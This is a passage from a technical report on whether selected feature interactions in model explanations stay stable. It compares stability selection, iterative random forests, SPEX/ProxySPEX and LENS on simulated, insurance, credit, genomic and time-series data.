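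With too few rows, false lower-order interactions appeared. For the three-dimensional board, they disappeared as the number of rows increased. For the seven-dimensional board, the method reliably detected the seven-way interaction, but even very large samples did not give precise scores.

The difference comes from how the Möbius index is calculated. Bordt and von Luxburg's scores equal this index when they include groups of every size. Every masked prediction that hides at least one relevant coordinate should be 0.5, but an average over 100 rows has a standard error of 0.05. On the three-dimensional board, the score of a pair combines four such predictions and has a standard error of 0.10. On the seven-dimensional board, the score of a group of six features combines 64 of them and has a standard error of 0.40, almost as large as the true seven-way interaction of size 0.5.

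Real data gave a similar result. Bordt and von Luxburg trained a nearest-neighbor classifier, which predicts from the most similar known cases, on census data from California. It predicted from ten characteristics whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. With 500 rows per masked prediction, the explanation of one person's result included false interactions among four and five features. With 5,000 rows it looked almost the same as with all 133,549. A few of the individual scores show what changed:

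| Group of features | 500 rows | 5,000 rows | 133,549 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong pair | 0.0752 | 0.0695 | 0.0677 |
| A weaker pair | −0.0286 | −0.0298 | −0.0304 |
| A triple | −0.0274 | −0.0141 | −0.0079 |
| A group of four | 0.0045 | −0.0030 | −0.0049 |

At 500 rows, the triple seems about as strong as the weaker pair, but with all the data the pair is nearly four times as strong. The score of the group of four changes sign. These scores changed even though the explanation at 500 rows already required 512,000 predictions. A ranking that mixes interaction orders could therefore list too many large groups when the sample is small and replace them with pairs as the sample grows.

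Explanations without any of this sampling error still contain the model's errors. On seven synthetic functions with known interacting pairs, Oh calculated precision at k for each row, with k equal to the number of true pairs. TreeSHAP-IQ, which has no sampling error, scored 0.91 on both random forests and boosted trees. When Oh applied CBFI and k-SII to the true functions instead of fitted models, both scored almost exactly 1.

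The missing 9 percent probably comes from rows where the true interaction is weak. For a term like 5x₃x₄, the local interaction is close to zero when either feature is near its average, so a small false interaction in the fitted model can outrank it. After averaging over 20 rows, all three methods ranked the true pairs first on every function and every model they could handle. A global list can therefore be correct even when many of the local lists contain mistakes.

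### Faithfulness on language models

For long texts, researchers have no exact list of interactions to compare with. With Kang and colleagues' settings, SPEX uses roughly 3,840 × log₂(n) queries for n words, or about 26,000 for 100 words and 38,000 for 1,000.

Instead of checking the selected interactions, Kang and colleagues check the surrogate, the short formula that SPEX builds from them. They generate 10,000 new random masks and compare the surrogate's predictions with the model's. The result is a score called faithfulness:

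R² = 1 − (squared error of the surrogate) / (squared deviation of the model's predictions from their mean)

A faithfulness of 1 means the surrogate matches the model on every mask, and 0 means it does no better than a constant.

Two surrogates can both have high faithfulness and still list mostly different interactions. In the Fourier expansion, a surrogate's mean squared error equals the sum of the squared errors in its coefficients. A surrogate with a faithfulness of 0.9 must therefore include every group of features that accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance in the predictions, but it can leave out many weaker ones. Suppose one group accounts for 80 percent of the variance and twenty others for 1 percent each. A surrogate with the strong group and any ten of the others has a faithfulness of 0.9, so two such surrogates may share only one of their eleven interactions.

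Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on movie reviews and two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. On long inputs, its surrogates were up to 20 percent more faithful than those of methods that score only single features. On short inputs, where methods can score all groups of features up to a chosen order, SPEX was about as faithful as the best methods that do so.

HotpotQA also allows a comparison with human judgment, because annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. For each of the ten strongest interactions, Kang and colleagues calculated the share of its sentences that the annotators marked, then averaged the ten shares. SPEX had a higher average than third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shapley at every number of queries, and it came close to its maximum with relatively few queries. In one text of 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction consisted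 of exactly the three marked sentences.

This recovery rate is the closest measure in the SPEX experiments to tracking a list of interactions as the budget grows, but it can stay constant while the list changes. If annotators marked sentences A, B and C, the different interactions A–B and B–C both get the full score. The maximum rate in this example is also below 1, because three sentences form only seven groups (including single sentences) and the list holds ten interactions. The annotators also marked what a reader needs, which a model may not have used.

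### A tenfold saving in queries

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of queries by assuming that large interactions rarely occur alone. If three words interact strongly, some of the pairs within them usually do too. To test this, they ran SPEX until its faithfulness exceeded 0.9 on 20 inputs from each of two tasks, rating reviews and matching images to captions. They then removed one feature at a time from each of the strongest interactions. On average, more than 80 percent of the resulting smaller groups were also among the strongest.

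ProxySPEX takes advantage of this pattern in three steps:

1. Query the language model on random masks.
2. Train boosted decision trees to predict the model's output from the mask.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep the largest.

Boosted trees suit the task because they build up interactions one split at a time. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set of trees. If the data allow it, a final regression adjusts the sizes of the coefficients.

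The main tests used budgets of 2, 4, 6 or 8 times n log₂(n) queries, where n is the number of input features. For a 256-word review, this is 4,096 to 16,384 queries. Butler and colleagues used four datasets, with inputs of 60 to 512 features, and measured faithfulness on 1,000 new masks per input. ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 percent more faithful on average than a lasso regression on single features. As the budget grew, ProxySPEX continued to improve, but the lasso stopped improving because it cannot represent interactions. SPEX caught up with the lasso only at the larger budgets.

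On the reviews and the image captions, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX to reach the same faithfulness. It was only about three times as fast on the reviews and about five times as fast on the captions, because training the trees also takes time.

Butler and colleagues also used each surrogate to choose which features to remove to change the model's output the most. With 8n log₂(n) queries, removing the features ProxySPEX chose changed the output more than removing the lasso's choices on all four datasets. SPEX beat the lasso only on the reviews.

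The tenfold saving depends on the model's interactions having this nested structure. A checkerboard function lacks it because its one large interaction contains no smaller ones, so a tree that splits on one feature at a time has no signal for choosing its first split. The evidence that language models do have nested interactions comes from surrogates that SPEX had already fitted, so it covers only interactions that SPEX can find.

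The saving also concerns faithfulness, and equally faithful surrogates can list different interactions. The main experiments on SPEX and ProxySPEX do not compare the interactions selected at different query budgets. The TabDistill comparison does if its samples were queries, but only for small tables. A similar test on language models could start with texts of about 14 words, where computing exact lists is feasible, and check whether the budget at which faithfulness levels off is also enough for the selected interactions to match the exact ones.

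## Repeating the selection on resampled or separate data

Extra queries make the explanation of one fitted model more exact, but they can't show whether a new sample would lead to the same interactions. Comparing a small sample with a large one tests this only once, and an interaction may be selected from both samples by chance. Other designs repeat the selection many times, or train a second model on separate data and check whether it has learned the same pattern.

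### Selection frequencies

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, run a selection method on many random halves of the data. They keep each candidate whose selection frequency, the share of halves in which the method selects it, reaches a cutoff π. Candidates can be single features or interactions. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, describe about 100 halves as typical. According to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend a cutoff between 0.6 and 0.9 and found that the exact value matters little.

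Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples. They shuffled the values of all but six genes among the samples, so that the shuffled genes could not help predict vitamin production. An ordinary lasso, with its penalty chosen for predictive accuracy, included 14 shuffled genes. Stability selection ranked four of the six unshuffled genes above every shuffled one, and it ranked all six above them when randomness was added to the lasso itself.

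They also proved a limit on errors. If the method selects k of N candidates from each half, the expected number of false candidates on the final list is at most

k² / ((2π − 1) N)

Two random lists of k pairs out of N would share k²/N pairs on average, so the guarantee is weakest where chance overlap is highest. With lists of eight and a cutoff of 0.9, the limit is 0.07 false pairs for 50 features (1,225 pairs) but 3.8 for seven features (21 pairs). The guarantee is therefore very weak for tables with as few features as those in the TabDistill comparison.

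The proof assumes that the method does at least as well as random guessing and that all false candidates are equally likely to be selected. The second assumption is doubtful for interactions. In simulations by Gao and Sun, 83 percent of the false pairs that FAST selected contained a feature with a main effect, although most features had none.

Shah and Samworth avoid both assumptions by drawing the halves in pairs that share no rows. Their guarantee limits how many rarely selected candidates reach the final list, whether or not those candidates are false. If a method selects 50 of 1,000 candidates from each half and the cutoff is 0.6, the final list will contain, on average, at most a quarter as many candidates with below-average selection probability as the list from a single half. A false interaction that the method selects from nearly every sample will still pass the cutoff.

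Selection frequencies also come from subsamples half the size of the data, so an interaction that the method can detect only with all the rows may have a low frequency. *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) generalizes the procedure to smaller parts of the data. An analyst could use several subsample sizes to see how each interaction's frequency changes as the sample grows.

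An average overlap contains less information than these frequencies. If a method selects a candidate with probability P, two lists from separate samples of the same size both contain it with probability P². The expected overlap is therefore

(sum of P² over all candidates) / k

Suppose a method selects eight of 56 candidate interactions. It might always select the same five and pick the other three at random, or it might pick all eight from a group of 13, each with a 62 percent chance of being selected. In both cases, two lists would share about five interactions on average. Running the method on many random halves of the data would distinguish the cases by showing how often each interaction is selected. If stability selection kept only the interactions selected in at least 70 percent of the halves, it would keep five in the first case and probably very few or none in the second.

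Correlated features can make selection frequencies misleadingly low. If two features are near-duplicates, a method may select an interaction with one of them in half of the samples and with the other in the rest. Each interaction then has a frequency of 0.5 and misses a cutoff of 0.6, even though the method selects one or the other in every sample.

### Stability scores from random forests

Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017), in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, built repetition into a method for finding interactions of any order. The method first trains a series of random forests, each giving more weight to the features that were most important in the previous one, so later trees tend to split on the same features. It then finds groups of features that often occur together on the trees' paths by taking the features on one row's path and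 keeping only those that also appear on the paths of several other randomly chosen rows. Any group that remains must be common, and the method doesn't need to list every possible triple or larger group.

Finally, the method draws B bootstrap samples, each with as many rows as the original data, drawn with replacement. It grows a new forest on each and repeats the search. The stability score of a group S is

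sta(S) = (number of bootstrap samples in which the search finds S) / B

Basu and colleagues used this method to study enhancers, stretches of DNA that help switch genes on. They trained on 3,912 DNA sequences from fruit fly embryos, using measurements of where 23 gene-regulating proteins bind. Twenty pairs of proteins scored above 0.5, and biologists had already reported 80 percent of them as physical interactions. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the 253 possible pairs biologists had already reported. The method also gave a score of 1.0 to a group of three proteins, Zelda, Giant and Twist, which Basu and colleagues propose for follow-up experiments.

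These scores are fairly coarse. Basu and colleagues used 10 to 30 bootstrap samples, so a score of 0.5 has a standard error between 0.09 and 0.16. The scores are also probably higher than the frequencies that separate datasets would give. A bootstrap sample contains about 63 percent of the original rows, so any two samples share many rows. Every bootstrap forest also uses feature weights from earlier forests fitted to the complete data, which steers them all toward the same features.

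Kumbier, Basu and colleagues (2018), in *Refining interaction search through signed iterative Random Forests*, later changed the search to record whether each feature has to be high or low. On the same enhancer problem, it found 15 of the 20 pairs. A result that is stable under resampling can still have a simpler explanation, so they also compared the scores with those expected if the data had only some simpler, known structure.

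### Interactions that are often selected but rarely together

A list assembled from selection frequencies may not match the list from any one model. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, worked out when this can happen. If a method selects each of two features in at least a share π of the models, they appear together in at least a share 2π − 1. At a cutoff of 0.7, any two selected features therefore appear together in at least 40 percent of the models. Four selected features, however, may never all appear in the same model. Suppose there are ten models, and the first feature is missing from models 1 to 3, the second from 4 to 6, the third from 7 to 9 and the fourth from model 10. Each feature appears in at least 70 percent of the models, but every model lacks one of them.

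Bensmail studied lists of single genes, but the same arithmetic applies to interactions. In one experiment, logistic regressions with different penalties distinguished tumors from normal tissue. At a cutoff of 0.7, at least one model contained all 24 genes on the final list. The problem appeared only at a cutoff of 0.3, well below the usual range, where the list had 56 genes and the closest model contained only 79 percent of them.

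Averaging can cause a much larger mismatch. Bensmail reconstructed a published method for predicting tumors' resistance to radiation and refitted it on 20 resamples of 915 tumors. Two refits shared only about nine of their top 50 genes. Averaging the importance scores over all 20 refits gave a new top 50, and the closest refit contained 23 of those genes. None of them was in the top 50 of every refit. When Bensmail selected genes by selection frequency instead, only four reached a cutoff of 0.7.

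Bensmail also checked whether the disagreement came from the models or from the patients used to explain them. Explaining one model with two separate groups of 40 patients gave top-50 lists with a Jaccard index of 0.89, while explaining two models with the same 40 patients gave 0.11. Nearly all the instability came from retraining, so explaining one model on many subsets of patients would have missed it.

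Analysts can check joint support directly, because Meinshausen and Bühlmann also define selection frequency for sets. For a list of eight interactions, analysts would count the samples in which the method selects all eight.

### How LENS checks whether a pattern replicates

The designs so far count two selections as the same if they name the same features. Two models can both have a strong interaction between age and location, however, and disagree about which locations matter. LENS, the method that Gao and Sun propose for selecting pairs, compares the interaction patterns themselves:

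1. Split the data into three parts, for discovery, confirmation and evaluation. Train one model on the discovery part and another of the same type on the confirmation part.
2. For each pair of features, set both to each combination of values on a grid. Keep the other features as they are in real rows, and average the discovery model's predictions.
3. Remove the main effects from this table of averages. What remains is the residual table, and the root mean square of its cells is the pair's strength, a.
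4. Make the same table with the confirmation model and the evaluation rows, and calculate how much of the discovery pattern it contains.
5. Keep the pairs for which the reproduced pattern is clearly strong enough.

The fourth step uses the replication ratio

θ = Σ (discovery residual × confirmation residual) / Σ (discovery residual)²

where the sums run over the cells of the table, weighted by how common each value is. The ratio is 1 if the second model has an identical pattern and 0.5 if it has the same pattern at half the strength. In the small table at the start of this report, the unusual cell was at x₁ = 3. If the second model had an equally unusual cell at x₁ = 1 instead, the interaction would be just as strong, but the ratio would be −0.5.

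The reproduced strength is θa. To keep a pair, LENS requires this to be significantly above the largest of three amounts:

- a quarter of the pair's own strength, a
- a quarter of the typical strength of all pairs
- 2 percent of the standard deviation of the discovery model's predictions

To test this, LENS calculates a separate ratio for each evaluation row and measures how many standard errors the average is above the required value. It then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which allows for testing many pairs at once. With N pairs, it keeps the r pairs with the smallest p-values, where r is the largest number for which the r-th smallest is at most

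0.05 r / (N (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N))

For 36 pairs, a single pair would need a p-value below about 0.0003 to pass, and if no pair passes, the list is empty. The correction remains valid when the tests depend on each other, as they do here because they all use the same two models.

### Two pairs from motor insurance

Gao and Sun applied LENS to 678,013 French motor insurance policies with nine features, using boosted trees that predict the logarithm of the claim rate. The table shows the results for two pairs in one split of the data.

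| | Vehicle age × brand | Vehicle age × region |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by strength | 1 | 5 |
| Strength in the discovery model | 0.151 | 0.060 |
| Replication ratio | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Reproduced strength | 0.118 | 0.0019 |
| Required strength | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| Kept | yes | no |

Most of the first interaction comes from one cell, new cars of brand B12. The discovery model predicts 2.3 times as many claims for these cars as their age and brand would separately imply, and the confirmation model gives nearly the same ratio. The raw data show the same effect. New B12 cars had 0.45 claims per policy-year. The rate was only 0.08 once B12 cars were older, and other brands' new cars ranged from 0.10 to 0.19.

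The second interaction is mainly a separate correction for new cars in each region. The confirmation model's corrections are about the same size but do not match the first model's in most regions. Each model had data on only a few hundred to a few thousand new cars per region, so both were probably fitting noise.

An overlap test would probably count this second pair as stable, because it ranked fourth on average across five splits and was among the top five in four of them. But the second model never reproduced more than 21 percent of the pair's pattern, and LENS never kept the pair. LENS did keep vehicle power with driver age, and brand with fuel type, in all five splits. Their average replication ratios were 0.80 and 0.99, but they ranked only about 20th of 36, so a list of the top eight would usually leave them out.

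Eleven pairs passed in at least four of the five splits. They include all eight interactions identified in either of two earlier actuarial studies.

### What a second model can and cannot cancel

Proofs by Gao and Sun explain why LENS needs both a second model and a minimum strength. Let ρ be the average residual table that a learning algorithm would produce over many training samples. The expected strength of a pair in one model, squared, is

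(strength of ρ)² + variance between training samples

The second term makes a pair look stronger even if ρ is zero. When LENS multiplies the residuals of two separately trained models, their independent errors cancel on average, so only the first term remains.

Repeating the selection does not cancel errors that the algorithm makes on every sample. Suppose the true function is ax₁ + bx₂, where both features are −1 or 1, and the model is a tree with three leaves. The tree splits on x₁, then splits on x₂ only where x₁ = 1. Its predictions are ax₁ + (b/2)x₂ + (b/2)x₁x₂, so they contain an interaction that the true function lacks. Another tree built the same way will reproduce this interaction exactly.

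Such shared errors are often small, but a ratio does not depend on their size. Gao and Sun proved that a rule based only on the ratio can keep arbitrarily weak patterns, even with unlimited data. With a fixed minimum strength, LENS will eventually keep the pairs above the minimum and reject those below it. In one simulation with 50 features and no interactions, neural networks reproduced each other's errors so closely that LENS kept an average of 403 pairs without a minimum tied to the spread of the predictions, and none with it.

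They also proved that, with enough evaluation rows, at most 5 percent of the pairs on a list are expected to be false, meaning that the second model does not reproduce them at the required strength. The guarantee applies only to the two models already trained, so two new models might produce a different list.

Another theorem shows that all true pairs rank above all others if the error in every estimated table is less than half the strength of the weakest true interaction. Every false pair then has an estimated strength below half that of the weakest true interaction, and every true pair has one above it. The H² statistic has no such guarantee. For the model 10x₁ + x₁x₂ + εx₃x₄, with every feature equal to −1 or 1, H² is 1/101 for x₁ and x₂ and 1 for x₃ and x₄, however small ε is.

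### DIAMOND, iLOCO and FAST on known interactions

Gao and Sun compared LENS with several other methods on simulated data. DIAMOND adds a fake copy of each feature, called a knockoff. A knockoff is correlated with the other features in the same way as the original, but gives no extra information about the outcome. DIAMOND keeps feature pairs that score clearly higher than pairs involving knockoffs. The method requires a model of how all the features vary together.

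The other main competitor comes from Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*. Its score measures how much the prediction error rises when the model has to do without certain features:

iLOCO = rise without j + rise without k − rise without both

If two features matter only through their interaction, removing either one removes the whole effect, so the separate rises in error add up to more than the joint rise and the score is positive. Two important but highly correlated features give a negative score, because each can replace the other. One version of iLOCO retrains the model for every feature and pair. The other trains many small models on random subsets of rows and features, called minipatches, and compares those that lack the features in question.

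The table shows results for three kinds of simulated data, each with 20,000 rows. The first has 50 features and no interactions, the second has 50 features and three interacting pairs, and the third consists of the ten standard test functions, with 30 features. LENS, DIAMOND, H² and the retraining version of iLOCO used boosted trees.

| Method | Runs with any false pair, no interactions | False share of list, three pairs | True pairs found, three pairs | False share of list, ten functions | True pairs found, ten functions |
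|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 10% | 1% | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| DIAMOND | 90% | 18% | 93% | 7% | 31% |
| H² with refitted null models | 100% | 96% | 100% | 72% | 96% |
| iLOCO, retraining | 45% | 98% | 100% | 67% | 60% |
| iLOCO, minipatches | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 30% |
| FAST | 30% | 85% | 100% | 51% | 90% |

Many of the true pairs in the ten functions are very weak. Gao and Sun call a pair material if its strength is at least 2 percent of the function's spread. LENS with boosted trees found 91 percent of the material pairs, and DIAMOND found 45 percent. FAST found all of them, but half of the pairs it listed were false. The 2 percent definition favors LENS because LENS uses the same minimum strength. With a limit of 1 percent, LENS still had a large lead, finding 76 to 81 percent of the pairs compared with 38 percent for DIAMOND.

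The other methods' false pairs have different causes. Nearly all of DIAMOND's false pairs joined two features with main effects. A fitted model attributes a small part of these effects to the pair, and the knockoffs cannot reproduce this because they have no effects. Gao and Sun set the number of pairs FAST selects by accuracy on held-out data, which favors any pair that helps the model fit curvature it had missed in a main effect.

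In the retraining version of iLOCO, the confidence intervals from Little and colleagues apply to the particular models trained, so they cover the uncertainty from a limited number of test rows but not the variation from retraining. For two irrelevant features, the score compares four slightly different fits and is rarely exactly zero. With enough test rows, the interval can therefore exclude zero even when the difference is meaningless. With 50 features and three true pairs, the method returned 399 pairs on average.

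Every method did worse with correlated features, though LENS was affected much less with neural networks than with boosted trees. In the simulation with noisy copies of two interacting features, both boosted-tree models learned the false pairs at about a seventh of the true pair's strength, so LENS kept them. Raising the minimum enough to remove them also removed 84 percent of the material pairs in the ten test functions. DIAMOND missed the true pair in 45 to 80 percent of runs. Gao and Sun suggest that using a different learning algorithm for the second model would probably remove such false pairs, but they did not test this.

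### Lists that grow with the evidence

Gao and Sun also ran LENS on the insurance data with fewer policies. They added each list of pairs to an additive model and measured the model's error on new policies (Poisson deviance, where lower is better).

| Policies per model | Pairs kept | Share of these kept with all the data | Error, no pairs | Error, LENS pairs | Error, all 36 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
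| 20,000 | 6.6 | 73% | 0.3159 | 0.3132 | 0.3143 |
| 50,000 | 9.0 | 82% | 0.3145 | 0.3117 | 0.3119 |
| 184,000 | 12.0 | 100% | 0.3128 | 0.3095 | 0.3091 |

Since the final list contains a third of all pairs, about 33 percent of a random small-sample list would appear in it by chance. The observed 73 and 82 percent are much higher, though some of the agreement may come from shared policies if the small samples were part of the large ones.

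These percentages count only the pairs lost from the smaller list, whereas a Jaccard index would also count the pairs added. About 4.8 of the 6.6 pairs remain on the final list of 12, which gives a Jaccard index of roughly 0.35. That value makes the selection look unstable, even though most of the change consists of new pairs. In a list of fixed length, every new entry has to replace an old one.

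A fixed length also forces a method to fill the list when there is little evidence. With 20,000 policies, the seven strongest pairs in the discovery model and the LENS list shared only two pairs on average. The strongest pairs missing from the LENS list had replication ratios between −0.23 and 0.23. In every split, a list of the strongest pairs gave worse predictions than a LENS list of the same length.

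On the two credit datasets, the lists were short and unstable. LENS kept an average of 2.0 pairs for 10,459 credit applications and 5.2 for 30,000 card holders, out of 253 possible pairs for each. Lists from different splits had an average Jaccard index of 0.05 for the applications and 0.21 for the card holders. Both values are above the roughly 0.01 or less expected by chance for lists this short. On the card data, one pair appeared in all five splits, and the most recent month's repayment status was in 16 of the 26 selections. The features involved were therefore more stable than the exact pairs.

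Gao and Sun attribute the changing lists to weak interactions, and the prediction errors support this. The selected pairs left the error unchanged on the applications and reduced it by only 0.0009 on the card data. Without the minimum tied to the spread of the predictions, LENS kept 23 and 35 pairs, and the errors rose.

The length of a LENS list still depends on where the user sets that minimum. For the credit applications, lowering it from 2 to 1 percent increased the average length from 2.0 pairs to 10.4, and raising it to 3 percent reduced the average to 0.2. Changing the significance level from 0.01 to 0.2 made almost no difference.

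### What each design detects and costs

Another experiment by Gao and Sun shows that comparing only the names of the selected pairs lets many false pairs through. They kept a pair if it was strong enough in both models, without checking whether the patterns matched. In the simulation with 50 features and three true pairs, this rule kept 5.9 pairs on average, and about half were false. With the pattern comparison, LENS kept 3.0 pairs, and 1 percent were false. The names-only rule also returned false pairs in every run without interactions. The two models were trained on separate data, so shared rows cannot explain the false matches.

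An overlap test also works for interactions of any order, while LENS tests only pairs and can miss those whose effects cancel out when averaged over the other features. It applies to any selection method, including those that return rules or count local explanations. Comparing selections across sample sizes can also reveal a gradual shift from one kind of interaction to another, which repeated samples of a single size would miss.

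| Design | Models to fit | Rows per model | Result for each interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small and one large sample | 2 | different for each | on both lists or not |
| Stability selection | about 100 | half | selection frequency |
| Iterative random forests | 10 to 30 forests, plus the initial series | a bootstrap sample | stability score |
| LENS | 2 | a third | share of the pattern reproduced |

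The number of models a test needs matters most when training is slow. A test that builds its cutoff from B refitted models cannot produce a p-value below 1/(B + 1), so it needs about 63,000 refits to keep three of 1,225 pairs under the same correction. Gao and Sun estimate that this would take five days on one graphics processor. LENS took about four minutes, mostly to compute 1.7 billion predictions.

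For TabDistill, explaining the model takes more computation than fitting it. One list of interactions for the Fiat 500 data takes about half a million masked predictions, so stability selection with 100 half-samples would take about 26 million. LENS would need at most about two million with a grid of 12 values per feature, but each model would be fitted to only about 340 cars. Even the smallest dataset in Gao and Sun's experiments provided about 2,800 rows per model.

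## What low and high overlap show about reliability

Suppose that a method's lists of eight interactions from 100 and 500 rows share only two entries. An analyst who concludes that the lists are unreliable is relying on an argument with several steps:

1. The two lists share few interactions, even after allowing for chance agreement and near misses.
2. Both lists are attempts to answer the same question, such as which eight interactions are strongest in the population.
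3. That question has exactly one right answer.
4. Therefore, at least one of the lists contains several wrong entries.
5. The analyst can't tell which entries are wrong, so neither list deserves trust.

What low overlap shows about reliability depends largely on why the overlap is low. If there is only one correct list and it has eight interactions, then two lists of eight that share only two must include at least six wrong interactions, because they name 14 different ones between them. But there may be several correct lists, or no correct list of exactly eight. Each list may also correctly describe its own fitted model. Even if some entries are wrong, they may all be in the last few places.

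| Cause of low overlap | What is unreliable | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy scores | possibly the whole list | use more rows or queries and see whether overlap rises |
| Small margin | the last few places | compare the gap at the cutoff with the errors in the scores |
| Interchangeable features | the names on the list | measure the correlations, then refit without one of the features |
| No real interaction | the whole list | compare predictions with those of an additive model |
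| More real interactions than places | the claim that the list is complete | test each entry on new data, and try longer lists |

### Noise in the scores

In a simple model of a noisy ranking, each candidate has a true score, and its observed score is the true score plus an independent random error. Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany (2012), in *Ranking Under Uncertainty*, used this model to calculate how closely the observed ranking matches the true one. If the true scores and the errors are both normally distributed, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the expected share of pairs of candidates in the right order is

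1/2 + arctan(σ₁/σ₂) / π

When the errors are as large as the spread of the true scores, 75 percent of pairs are in the right order, but the observed top tenth contains only 47 percent of the true top tenth. Much of this difference arises because random ordering would get 50 percent of pairs right but place only 10 percent of the true top tenth in the observed top tenth. Zuk and colleagues also point to the list's sharp cutoff, since a candidate that slips from just above it to just below counts as completely lost.

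In the same example, two lists from separate samples share only 32 percent of their entries, although each contains 47 percent of the correct ones. The two lists contain different errors, so they overlap less with each other than with the correct list. Overlap between lists from two small samples therefore understates their accuracy.

The best evidence on how overlap grows with sample size comes from cancer research, where several groups had published lists of genes for predicting how a patient will fare that had almost nothing in common. In *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006) calculated that two breast cancer studies would each need several thousand patients for their lists to overlap by 50 percent. Zuk and colleagues later calculated, for six cancer datasets, how much a study's list would overlap with the true list. This overlap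 starts at 1 percent, the chance level, and reaches about 50 percent at around 1,000 patients. As the model predicts, a study needs fewer patients to reach a given overlap with the true list than with another study's list.

In *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, Kim (2009) checked the first calculation on 1,372 breast cancer patients from eight studies. Kim drew random groups of patients, selected the 100 genes most strongly related to survival in each group, and compared the lists. The average overlap was 1.3 percent with 100 patients per group and 16.6 percent with 600. These results agree well with the first calculation, which according to Kim required 500 to 800 patients for an overlap of 20 percent and 2,000 to 3,000 for 50 percent. However, Kim drew all the groups from the same patients, so two groups of 600 shared about 262 people, and lists from groups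 with no patients in common would probably have overlapped less.

These numbers do not carry over to a table with seven features, which has 21 pairs to choose from instead of thousands of genes, but the same check applies. If noise is causing the low overlap, overlap should keep rising as the sample grows. If extra queries alone don't raise it, adding rows may.

Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, found such a rise for interactions. They studied a neural network for time series that reports which variables modulate (strengthen or weaken) the effects of others. They simulated data with two true modulators and trained the network five times at each sample size. It recovered both modulators in none of the five runs with 1,000 time points, four with 5,000, and all five with 25,000.

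More data does not remove every kind of error. In another comparison by Kuskova and colleagues, the network recovered the right modulators in 12 of 15 runs. The three failures, one each at 5,000, 25,000 and 100,000 time points, all used the same random starting weights. This error came from training, and training again from other starting weights would reveal it.

### A small margin at the cutoff

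Let m be the margin, the gap in true score at the cutoff, and suppose that every estimated score ŝ is within m/2 of the true score s. For any interaction i in the true top k and any interaction j outside it, sᵢ is at least sⱼ + m, so

ŝᵢ > sᵢ − m/2 ≥ sⱼ + m/2 > ŝⱼ

Every interaction in the true top k therefore still ranks above every other candidate, so errors this small can change the order of the list but not which interactions are on it.

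This can require a very large number of samples. Oh measured a typical error of about 0.08 for CBFI scores with 100 background rows. If the margin is 0.02, the errors must be below 0.01, which is an eighth of what Oh measured. Because error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, this takes 64 times as many background rows, or about 6,400.

Even 6,400 samples would not guarantee the right list, because 0.08 is a typical error and some errors are larger. About a third of the scores would be off by more than 0.01, and the last interaction selected would swap places with the first one left out about 8 percent of the time. If the errors are normally distributed, it would take about 62,000 samples to be 95 percent sure that the scores for all 28 pairs from an eight-feature table are within 0.01. Fewer may be enough in practice, because some errors do not change the list, such as one that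 raises every score equally or one in a score far from the cutoff.

When the eighth and ninth candidates are nearly tied and the other gaps are wide, swapping those two only lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.875. The top seven entries remain trustworthy, and the analyst could shorten the list to seven or report the eighth and ninth as tied. An overlap of 0.5 requires either a cluster of candidates with similar scores around the cutoff or a different explanation.

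The gap between the top modulator and the runner-up in a single fitted model is reassuring only if it is large compared with the variation between separately trained models. Kuskova and colleagues applied their network to the daily volatility of eight stock market indices. In each fitted model, the top modulator scored 1.9 to 5.8 times as high as the runner-up, but two training runs agreed on the top modulator only 44 percent of the time.

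### Features that can replace each other

The stock market indices rise and fall together, so the data contain little information about which of them modulates an effect. Kuskova and colleagues proved that the data can't identify the modulator at all in the extreme case, where two candidates always have the same value x. Suppose the model multiplies an effect by e^(ax) for the first candidate and by e^(bx) for the second. The product is e^((a+b)x), so the predictions depend only on a + b. A model that gives all the weight to the first candidate fits exactly as well as one that gives it all to the second. Adding more rows doesn't help if the two features are equal in those rows too.

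The same problem can affect the order of an interaction. If x₃ always equals x₁, the triple x₁x₂x₃ equals x₁²x₂, which involves only a pair. A method may then list a pair from one sample and a triple from another, even though the predictions are the same.

To detect this before training a model, Kuskova and colleagues calculate the effective rank of the candidate features:

effective rank = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

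Here the λ are the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix, which measure how much the data vary in each independent direction. For two features with equal variance and correlation ρ, the effective rank is 2/(1 + ρ²). It is 2 if the features are uncorrelated, 1.6 if ρ is 0.5, 1.1 if ρ is 0.9, and 1 if the features are identical.

In a simulation with 25,000 time points, Kuskova and colleagues gradually raised the correlation between the two true modulators. At correlations of 0.99 and 1, the network recovered the right modulators in none of ten runs. They say more data cannot solve this problem, but their proof covers only perfectly dependent features. At 0.99, the features still differ sometimes, so a very large sample might be enough. In a linear model, estimating their separate effects would take about 50 times as many rows as it would for uncorrelated features, at the same precision.

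The real datasets are harder to interpret. For air quality in Beijing, Kuskova and colleagues expected temperature to modulate the effect of nitrogen dioxide on ozone, and the network ranked temperature first at all four monitoring sites, with an effective rank above 4. They also expected wind speed to modulate the relation between fine and coarser particles, but wind speed never ranked first, and the effective rank was about 3 or lower. They count this as a failed recovery. However, the network ranked dew point first at three of the four sites, which is fairly stable, so their expectation may have been wrong.

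Interchangeable features make the names on a list of interactions unreliable, but the list can still contain correct information. For example, it may be true in every sample that age interacts with one of two location variables, even if the selected variable keeps changing. An analyst can check for this by removing one of the two features and refitting the model. If the other takes its place and the predictions are just as accurate, the data do not distinguish between them. Finding out which one matters would then require new data in which they vary separately, for example from an experiment.

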